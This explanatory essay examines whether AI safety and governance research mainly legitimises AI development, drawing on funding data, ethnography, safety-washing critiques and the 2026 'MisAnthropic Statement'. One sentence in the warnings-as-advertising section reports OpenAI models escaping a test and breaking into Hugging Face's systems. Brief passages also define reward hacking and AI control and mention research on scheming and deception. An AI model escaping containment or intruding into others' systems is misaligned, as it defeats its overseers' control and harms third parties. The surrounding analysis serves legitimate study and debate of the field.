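# Does AI safety and governance research serve to justify AI development that would happen anyway?

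## What the charge says and whom it concerns

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Its technical side is mostly called alignment research, and its political and institutional side is mostly called AI governance research. Both have grown quickly alongside the commercial AI industry, and the companies that build the most capable systems employ many of the researchers. Critics say that the research mainly makes AI development look acceptable, and that the companies would build the same systems whatever the researchers found. The charge contains several claims that require different evidence, and two of them are hard to reconcile.

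### Alignment research and governance research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines alignment as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even when someone attacks the system or conditions differ from those of its training. Unlike most AI researchers, who show that a system can do something, alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, however hard a user pushes it. No finite set of tests can prove this, so companies always release on incomplete evidence, and critics can always point to the gaps in that evidence.

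Much of the practical agenda goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the 2016 paper gave technical form to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's worries about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). It set out five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted), oversight of systems whose work people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and reliability in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers now train models on human ratings of their answers, attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), try to work out what a network computes internally ("interpretability"), and design restrictions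 that would contain a misbehaving model ("AI control"). Some of this safety research also has a capability side effect, meaning that it improves what AI systems can do or how well they sell.

Governance researchers study questions such as what the law should require of developers, how an outside auditor could check a company's claims, and which dangerous capabilities should trigger restrictions. Their ideas feed into laws, technical standards and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. For example, it might require stronger protection against theft of a model once that model could help someone build a biological weapon.

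Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition of the field, under which a project counts as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that researchers and organisations in the field often talk about their work in ways that fit this definition badly. Because the definition depends on a project's aim, a project can meet it without reducing any harm, so a defender cannot answer the charge by pointing out that the work belongs to the field.

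### Employers and funders

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ some people to work on alignment and others to work on policy; Meta and xAI have smaller efforts. Among the non-profits, METR measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete, Redwood Research works on AI control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI studies policy. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2023, the British and American governments each set up an institute to study and test advanced models.

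About a thousand people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, by a count that misses many academics who do similar work under other labels. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) likens the companies' investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money they put into making systems more powerful. Her estimate is rough and measures only effort, though ten researchers with the authority to stop a release would matter more than five hundred without it.

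Philanthropy pays for much of the AI safety and governance research outside AI companies and governments. The sums below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of donors published by Manifund, a platform for charitable grants.

| Funder | Source of the money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
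| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mostly wealthy donors whom it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors; no money from major AI companies | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, with Moskovitz from 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15M | $40M |

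Coefficient's grants make up about 70% of the 2025 giving on the full list, although Manifund warns that many figures are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds Coefficient and also supplied about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied about $34 million of the same round. The judgement of a few people therefore strongly influences which independent research exists.

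Most of that money does not come from AI companies, which counts against the charge, but the separation is incomplete. The OpenAI Foundation has gone from nothing to second place in a year, and by 1 November 2026 it had not published a list of the grants it described in June as close to final. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million at Britain's AI Security Institute. Coefficient says that by default it will give away its shares in any AI company it invests in, so that its policy grants stay free of a financial interest. Some donors also want to restrain the industry. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, which are hard to reconcile with the view that the whole field serves AI companies.

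The charge is initially plausible because people who feared advanced AI helped to create three of the companies now competing to build it. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Tallinn was an early investor. Elon Musk, who had warned publicly about AI, co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in 2015. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, traces Altman's decision to the "doomer" canon, the body of writing on AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic with a stated focus on safety, and both Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in its first funding round. The founders' usual reason was that if somebody was going to build the technology anyway, cautious people should be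 at the front of the field.

### Ahmed and colleagues' study of the field

The best-known outside account of the community is an ethnography, a study of how a group lives and works. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how the field develops and maintains itself. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. This community draws on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and on longtermism, the view that the welfare of far-future people should weigh heavily in present decisions.

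The study examines four activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Each reinforces the others. The study illustrates this with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and decides to work on AI risk. She takes a job building large language models at a technology company and, in her spare time, reads forum posts about making them safer.

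Money sped the process up. The FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, committed large sums to organisations, research and media in this circle in 2022, then dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that year. The researchers used the fund as their way into the field. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed recalls that the community was not very large in 2022 but had many donors. Recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from philosophy and physics, and they read the same few books. The community had its own philanthropies, non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations, and much of its research appeared on web forums without peer review.

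Ahmed says that the community assumes companies will keep selling AI at scale, and so sets aside some remedies, such as not using AI at all for a given purpose. She also says that most of the people she interviewed were "very earnest". The community she describes could be supporting an industry without any member intending to.

The study documents shared reading, shared donors and shared assumptions, which cardiologists also have, and none of these makes a belief false. A description of how a community grew also cannot show what the AI industry would have looked like without it. The more damaging possibility is that a close-knit group fails to catch its own mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built an intellectual world outside the universities may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Navaie offers a little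 evidence on this. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed the limits of their results or the risks that remained. The sample is very small and only one person coded it, but it suggests that outside checking is weak and that researchers are reasonably candid about their work's limits.

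### Four claims inside the charge

Independence from the research is the claim that AI development would have gone the same way without safety research. Unresponsiveness to results is the claim that development continues whatever safety research finds. People often move from one claim to the other, but either can be true without the other. A smoke alarm that has never gone off has not changed what happened in a building, but the tenants would still leave if it rang. Similarly, a company whose safety tests have all come back clean may have developed AI just as it would have without the research, yet still be willing to stop if a result were bad. Conversely, a company may owe its founding, its staff and some of its techniques to safety research, yet ignore every warning its researchers now give.

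Legitimation means making an activity acceptable to the public, staff, investors or governments, whether or not anyone intends it. Excellent research can do this, perhaps better than poor research, because outsiders have good reason to trust it. Safety-washing is a narrower accusation. It means presenting work or products as making AI safer when they do little or nothing for safety. A company that acts on safety research can still gain legitimacy from it, and probably will if it visibly delays a product on safety grounds. A company that ignores its safety team doesn't necessarily gain legitimacy from the team's work, since nobody outside the company may have heard of it.

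The remaining claim is that the researchers are insincere or deceive themselves. Self-deception takes two forms. Rationalisation is explaining a choice with reasons that did not produce it, as when an engineer joins an AI company for the interesting work and comes to believe that she joined to make AI safe. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing, and it can happen before any choice is made. Researchers' financial interests are an obvious possible cause of it. Ahmed's remark about earnestness counts against the accusation of lying but not against that of self-deception, because people who deceive themselves are also earnest.

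Proving that safety researchers act in bad faith would settle little about the other three claims. Someone who is only there for the salary can find the flaw that stops a release, and a sincere researcher can spend ten years on reports that change nothing. Bad faith would not refute the researchers' arguments either. Asking whether safety research "justifies" AI development can mean asking whether it supplies a good reason for development or an excuse for it, though people can also use a sound reason as an excuse.

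### The tension between independence and legitimation

Critics often assert both that AI development would have happened anyway and that safety research is what lets it happen. Taken at full strength, these cannot both be right. The difficulty shows once the hidden step is written out:

1. Development would have gone the same way had safety research never existed.
2. Safety research makes development more acceptable to the public, staff, investors or governments.
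3. That acceptance affects how development goes.

Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three: the research raises acceptance of AI development, acceptance affects development, and development would have been the same without the research. If the first two are true, development would have been different without the research, so the third is false.

One reply is that acceptance makes no difference, because the companies have the money and nobody is in a position to stop them. In that case, the research does not affect whether AI gets built. A critic could still object that it gives the public a false picture or wastes people's working lives. Ahmed raises the second objection on Overthink, where she says that leading figures in the field never have to discuss what would be lost if they were wrong, and lists money, time and careers. This objection is serious, but it differs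 from the charge that the research helps to justify AI development, since wasted effort does not help anybody to build AI.

A critic who says the research legitimizes AI development can't also say that development would have gone exactly the same way without it, and has to say what the research changes. Without the research, companies might have built similar systems more slowly, on a smaller scale, with fewer good engineers or under stricter law. Each of these is a factual claim, and those about pace and scale depend on whether customers, investors and the companies' own boards would have hesitated without the reassurance.

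The critic's strongest ethnographic evidence concerns staffing. According to Ahmed, the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, has presented posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce existential risk. Some of the board's readers would presumably have refused to work for an AI company for any other reason. Safety ideas can therefore lead people to join these companies, but it is unknown how many joined who would otherwise have stayed away, or whether the companies would have struggled to replace them.

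The critic might allege regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. A milder version of the charge does not require anyone to have schemed. Ahmed argues that concern about AI-assisted biological weapons took policymakers' limited time away from rules for everyday uses of AI. If so, the research changed the law that companies face, and AI development was not independent of the research.

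The two claims are also compatible if they apply to different things. The industry as a whole might have developed in much the same way without safety research, while the research helped determine which companies attracted engineers, won contracts and gained the goodwill of governments. Critics who mean this should say so, because it is a charge against particular firms, not a claim about the overall course of the technology. Defenders should be equally specific. An executive who excuses her company's part in the race by saying that others would build AI anyway, but also says that her safety team makes a difference, should explain what that difference is.

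### An invented company

Suppose a company called Larkfield builds large language models and employs thirty safety researchers, who are good at their work and believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Larkfield's safety framework requires them to assess every model before release. Over three years they assess eleven models. They find nothing serious in seven and recommend delaying the other four, one of them because it gave usable help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Each time they recommend a delay, the chief executive thanks them, adds a paragraph to the published report and releases the model on the planned date.

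Larkfield's researchers are not insincere, but its release decisions are unresponsive to their findings. The four overruled recommendations show this, whereas the seven clean results would have led to the same releases even at a company that took its researchers very seriously. Larkfield is a case of decoupling, in which an organisation keeps formal policies that have little effect on what it does. If its sales staff also tell customers that the safety team "clears" every model, the company is safety-washing, even though every paper the team has published is sound.

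We can't yet tell whether the research legitimates Larkfield's business, because the facts so far involve only the safety team and the chief executive's office. Suppose that a hospital chain will buy only from a supplier with a safety team, and that a third of Larkfield's engineers would not have joined a company without one. The team then brings in money and staff, Larkfield trains a larger model sooner, and its development is not independent of the research. Now suppose instead that customers ask only about price and the engineers came for the pay. The team is then an expense that affects nothing else, so development is independent of the research, and the research does not legitimate the business. The researchers write the same memos in both cases, so someone who read only the memos could not tell the two cases apart.

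For its twelfth release, Larkfield might instead accept the team's advice, hold the model back for four months and lose its largest contract as a result. That would be a costly signal, an action that shows commitment because it would be too expensive for someone uncommitted. Larkfield would no longer be unresponsive, and people would probably find the company more acceptable than they did after eleven published reports.

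## How safety language can make AI development acceptable

In one version of the Larkfield story, a hospital chain bought from the company because it had a safety team. Critics believe something similar happens across the AI industry. On their account, a company names a danger in its own technology and then presents itself as the organisation best able to manage that danger. If outsiders believe this, customers trust its products, researchers join it, investors buy its shares, or a government lets it regulate itself. The company then uses these gains to grow and to build more powerful AI.

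Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the company's staff understand the risks well but are locked in a race (Fortune, 2026). He said they race on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly, so they have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. People who accept that theory will find Anthropic's growth more acceptable the more dangerous they think AI is.

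Safety language becomes objectionable when it leads people to trust a company more than its precautions justify. A fire brigade also warns people of a danger, offers to deal with it and receives money for this. People accept this because the brigade puts out fires and the town can see whether it does.

### From decoupling to safety-washing

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organisations, such as schools, hospitals and firms, have the same offices, procedures and job titles, even where these do little for the work, because adopting the structures society expects wins them support and resources. Those structures often fit the daily work badly. A school needs certified teachers and an approved curriculum before parents and officials will take it seriously, but no teacher can run a classroom minute by minute from a rulebook.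 Organisations cope by "decoupling", which means they keep the formal structure, let staff work as they see fit, and avoid close inspection of the results, which would expose the gap between the structure and the work.

Organizations can most easily decouple their formal policies from their practice where outsiders cannot measure results, as in AI safety, where testing always leaves gaps. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a company can gain acceptance merely by having a safety framework. Their theory doesn't imply that every framework is empty, and a company that followed its framework fully would gain the same acceptance.

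From 2018, scholars made a related accusation about AI ethics, calling some of the ethical principles that companies and governments were publishing "ethics washing", after the "greenwashing" of polluting firms. Ben Wagner, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), argued that firms were offering ethical commitments in place of binding law, and could choose whichever principles suited them. He proposed minimum conditions for taking such commitments seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight and openness about how the organisation makes decisions. An outsider could apply the same conditions to a safety framework today.

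The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Union's expert group on AI. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he complained that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Industry members objected to the term, and the published guidelines listed only "critical concerns". His account is first-hand evidence that companies weakened an ethics document. It is weaker evidence that the document prevented binding regulation, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 banned some forms of social scoring, though it does not cover military systems.

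Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, went further in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). He argued that technology companies had encouraged and funded academic work on AI ethics to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. In his view, companies accepted voluntary principles and moderate laws that required technical adjustments without hurting profits, but opposed laws that would curb or ban a technology. If he was right, a company can sincerely call for some regulation while resisting regulation that would change its plans.

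In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti accepted that companies exploit the language of ethics, but objected that some of their critics had begun to treat ethics itself as public relations. People who equate ethics with corporate advisory boards let companies define the word. People also need moral philosophy to argue that a product should not exist, and the claim that ethics washing is wrong is itself a moral argument. Her objection applies equally to safety. If the public comes to regard every safety finding as marketing, it will also ignore findings that ought to stop a release, which will benefit the company that wants to release the model.

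The word "safety-washing" came from people who wanted more safety research. Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), a post on LessWrong, where much of the alignment community writes, began with an example of greenwashing. The oil company Chevron spent little on a small butterfly preserve and far more on advertising it. Scholl predicted that as alignment research became more popular, more people would have a reason to exaggerate how much their projects contributed to it. He allowed that greenwashing sometimes does a little good and that some of the people involved care about the environment. In *Beware safety-washing* (2023), on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lizka Vaintrob urged readers not to assume that an AI group takes safety seriously enough because it talks about safety. A study of safety benchmarks later used "Safetywashing" as its title.

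Scholl and Vaintrob wanted to protect a field they valued from imitators, while Ochigame believed corporate interests had shaped his own field from the start. Both complaints are still current, and people who make one often reject the other.

### How companies write about safety

Two studies published in 2026 examined the companies' own documents. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "safety", worked from the top 25 results for each company, and finished collecting in July 2025. Most of the documents were posts about new policies and committees (38) or opinion pieces (28). They used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method that looks for ways language creates power or makes it seem natural.

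They found that the companies write at length about responsibility and spread it across their own staff, users, governments and civil society. The companies write much less clearly about accountability, meaning who has to explain and answer for a harm after it happens. Google, for example, advises governments to be cautious about changing liability law, arguing that the wrong rules might assign blame unfairly, stifle innovation or even reduce safety. Anthropic asks for regulation to be as "surgical" as possible.

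Several passages match the process that critics describe. OpenAI argues in its charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This makes technical leadership a condition of being useful on safety. Elsewhere OpenAI admits that it can learn only so much in a laboratory, and concludes that it should release systems gradually and learn from how people use them. The admission is honest and the conclusion may be sound, but OpenAI is using what it does not know about a product as a reason to release it.

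Anthropic compares its model evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. De and colleagues see such comparisons as borrowing legitimacy from industries with strong safety records. The comparison is also incomplete, because a government regulator can keep a reactor or an aircraft out of service, whereas an AI company usually decides for itself what to do after a bad evaluation.

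Some of the documents fit the critics' account less well. Google wrote that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic", and Anthropic urged governments to act promptly. De and colleagues interpret Google's remark as claiming authority over all the ordinary cases. That may be right, but if a company builds its authority both by resisting regulation and by inviting it, it is hard to imagine a document that would have counted against their reading. They did not compare AI companies with other companies, such as drug or car manufacturers, which might write about safety in a similar way. They acknowledge that their method is interpretive and that their findings do not generalise.

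Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) relied more on counting in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They tracked how often certain words appeared each year in 454 documents that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote between December 2015 and July 2025 (424 website articles and 30 research publications).

| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
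| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| governance | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. The article that used such words most was about a new compliance officer, and used them only in his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but just seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. The words were more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. Two of the three publications that used them most had co-authors from outside the company. OpenAI therefore seems to write differently for academics than for everyone else.

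The researchers conclude that there is significant ethics washing. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI talks about safety and risk and hardly ever about ethics. This doesn't fit the usual idea of ethics washing well, though the company could be using talk of safety as cover instead. The table also gives raw totals, so some of the rise after 2022 may reflect OpenAI publishing more. Word counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because in machine learning a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

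### Harms that fall outside "safety"

If calling a product "safe" makes it acceptable, it matters which harms the word covers. Deepak P. (2024) argues in *AI Safety* that it covers too few. He imagines a person whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with race or gender. The software has not malfunctioned or been hacked. The applicant may never learn why they were rejected, because the system gives no reasons and the official safety initiatives of 2023 barely called for the transparency that would reveal them. A system like this could pass as safe while it discriminates, so he says the label may give harmful AI a "veneer".

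Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has used the same word about Anthropic. She says, starting with its first safety policy, the company paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to the harm present-day chatbots do.

Deepak P.'s essay argues without data, and its main historical example is weak. He suggests that enthusiasm for AI safety shifted the EU's AI Act from the safety of people towards the safety of systems. However, he compares the 2021 draft law with a 2023 press release, which also promises respect for fundamental rights.

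In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue more broadly that the drive to build artificial general intelligence comes from the seven overlapping movements named in the acronym, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that people in them use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to escape accountability for the harm their systems do to marginalised groups. In this view, fear of catastrophe spurs the builders on instead of restraining them. As Silva and Oduro (2026) summarise the argument in *Whose Safety?*, the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first". The argument explains why people who fear a technology might hurry to build it. But a worry's origins do not show that it is mistaken, and many people who have never read longtermist writing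 share this one.

Silva and Oduro provide the most data on what safety research leaves out. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

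Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro told the models to count social bias as an ethics topic in most cases, as they acknowledge. They therefore also recorded the words each abstract used for racial harm, whichever field it belonged to. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described that harm in the language of safety. Even researchers who found that toxic-language filters, a safety measure, penalise speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem.

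Silva and Oduro also found that just 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) dealt mainly with AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This is awkward for defenders of the field, because the public case for AI safety rests heavily on the risk of catastrophe. The figure probably understates the amount of work on catastrophic risks, since much of it appears in company reports and on web forums, and researchers may study interpretability because they fear catastrophe. Silva and Oduro looked at the topics of conference papers and did not study whether safety papers reassure anyone.

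### Whether the language persuades anyone

The company documents and conference papers show what people wrote, but not whether readers believed it or acted on it. De and colleagues recognise this and suggest surveys and controlled experiments on how audiences respond to safety language. One such experiment could give half of its participants a company's ordinary product page and the other half the same page with a section on safety testing, then ask both groups whether they trust the company and whether they want stricter laws. If the second group trusted the company more and was less likely to want stricter laws, critics would have direct evidence that safety language has the effect they currently have to assume.

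Even that result would not show that AI development would otherwise have been slower. People might trust a company more without buying anything from it, and legislators might ignore their views. Comparing companies is more informative. Meta and xAI have smaller safety efforts than Anthropic or OpenAI and have still trained very large models, so a company evidently does not need a reputation for safety to build advanced AI. Such a reputation might still help one company overtake another, and the most prominent recent version of the charge is that it does.

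### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (systems that build their own successors) while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In a short preface, they concede that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but argue that only Anthropic portrays itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political advantage.

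At least 80 people had signed the statement by the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The signatories disagree sharply about AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, signed alongside the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, and George Hotz, who both want AI to advance faster, also signed, as did Metzinger and Torres. Many other signatories are AI safety researchers, so the statement can hardly mean that all safety research is a cover for industry.

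An alliance this broad shows that people with very different aims distrust Anthropic's image, though perhaps for incompatible reasons. The statement's wording suits both a campaigner for a pause, who thinks the company ignores a real danger, and an accelerationist, who may think it exaggerates the danger to gain power.

Some of the signatories have interests in the matter. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another company, River AI. Verdon runs a computing start-up, Extropic. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) also mentions Mary Rasenberger, whose Authors Guild is involved in disputes over the use of books to train AI. These interests don't make the accusations false, and most of the academics have no obvious stake in a rival. Exame also notes that the statement does not name its authors. The Center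 for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" the coalition, but later wrote in its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that it had led the statement.

Anthropic did weaken a pledge in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its record on regulation is more mixed than the signatories suggest. Exame reports that the company sought changes to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs without formally endorsing it. In 2025 it publicly supported SB 53, a California law that requires companies to disclose their safety practices. The Center for AI Safety replies that Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists those that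 would limit its plans. Ochigame said something similar about the industry in 2019.

The claim about investors is harder to assess, because Anthropic also offered them the prospect of rapid progress. According to Mint, its share prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps to build the next. Max Tegmark, a signatory who chairs the Future of Life Institute, complains that the company boasts to investors about self-improvement as a competitive advantage. The $81.3 billion that the company raised does not show why investors bought shares. If self-improvement attracted them, safety branding may have had little to do with it. Investors could also have wanted both, since a fast-growing company with a reputation for caution might look less likely to suffer a ruinous accident or a government ban.

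The Center for AI Safety also writes in its newsletter that safety organisations hesitate to criticise Anthropic because they fear losing money or career opportunities. Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, told the technology site Gizmodo that some groups had privately agreed with the statement but declined to sign it for such reasons. Outsiders cannot check these private conversations, but if his account is right, Anthropic's place in the safety community has protected it from some criticism as well as earning it goodwill. Other critics did not sign because they disagreed with the text. The researcher Nathan Lambert told Gizmodo that he found it too strong.

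The newsletter also contains the claim that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the sole funders of the AI safety ecosystem, which looks wrong. Most of the giving that Manifund listed for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic but does not lead it. The claim may become more accurate, since Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

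Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment. A week later Dario Amodei published a long post about some of the same matters, though he was answering a report of criticism from rival executives. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând la liberul arbitru în favoarea AI* (2026) that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He accepted that recursive self-improvement might need limits, and that it would not be safe to let Claude do this alone, but did not say what the limits should be.

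In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), says he is unsure whether expecting to be safer than a competitor can justify building a technology that threatens everyone's life. He is sure, however, that anyone who builds it for that reason has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By his standard, a company that warns of a reckless race should be judged on its efforts to end that race.

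Public warnings about AI can help a company win trust, but they can also help its opponents sue it. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleging that the companies do not understand their AI systems or know how to control them. The Center for AI Safety reports that the plaintiffs quote leading figures from all five companies acknowledging how severe the dangers are.

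## Whether warnings of danger are advertising or lobbying

The MisAnthropic signatories object to what Anthropic gains from its reputation for safety, while other critics object to the warnings themselves. When the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, these critics suspect an ulterior motive, though they disagree about what it is. Some say the warnings advertise the product's power. Others say they draw attention away from the harm AI already does, or prepare the public for laws that would shut out rivals. One warning could have all of these effects, but each effect needs its own evidence.

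### Warnings as advertising

"If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," wrote Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Michael Serazio teaches communication at Boston College. The argument behind his joke has four steps:

1. Customers and investors cannot easily judge how powerful an AI system is or will become.
2. A warning that AI could wipe out humanity implies that it is extremely powerful.
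3. People who believe this are more willing to buy AI products, or shares in AI companies.
4. Companies issue the warnings for that reason.

Serazio relies only on the first three. He says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks can be real.

A Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, which The Straits Times ran as *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, comes closer to the fourth step. Olson recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, then released it without any disaster. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies access to its Mythos model, because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Olson also cites research going back to the 1940s that found people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses in their case. GPT-2 is a fair example of a warning that mostly created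 intrigue. Mythos is a weaker example, because a few months later OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The fear of AI hacking was well founded, although a true warning can still attract customers.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told reporters that the companies' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash against AI, according to Daily Sabah. He has in mind people who are frightened by the danger, unlike Serazio, who is concerned with people impressed by it. A company might want both to impress investors and to calm voters, but a critic should say which audience a given warning is for.

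Evidence for the third step is thin. Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular", and a business might avoid software whose maker says it could escape human control. Executives can also raise money while playing down the danger. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, says there has been too much alarm, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who says he is not worried, runs a company worth $3 billion. An analyst could check whether orders or share prices rise after warnings that do not coincide with a new model, but companies often announce the two together.

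The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argues against the advertising theory in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He says AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking publicly about extinction, which would be odd if such talk helped sales. This is evidence that companies don't want as much alarm as possible. It is weaker evidence that they don't use alarm at all, since most firms also control what their staff say about products they advertise heavily.

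### Warnings as a distraction

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in September 2026 that people were again discussing existential risk at the expense of present dangers such as military AI. "These systems are already used to kill people," she said in the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says "the real danger is not in the future" and points to job losses, surveillance and growing concentrations of power.

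They argue that journalists and legislators have limited time. If talk of extinction uses it up, present harms will get less attention, and companies will escape rules that would cost them money today. Ahmed objects to the attention given to biological weapons on similar grounds.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tests the claim that fear of catastrophe displaces other fears. In three survey experiments, 10,800 people in Britain and the United States read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that such warnings don't distract the public. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who may pass only one AI law in several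 years and have to decide what goes into it.

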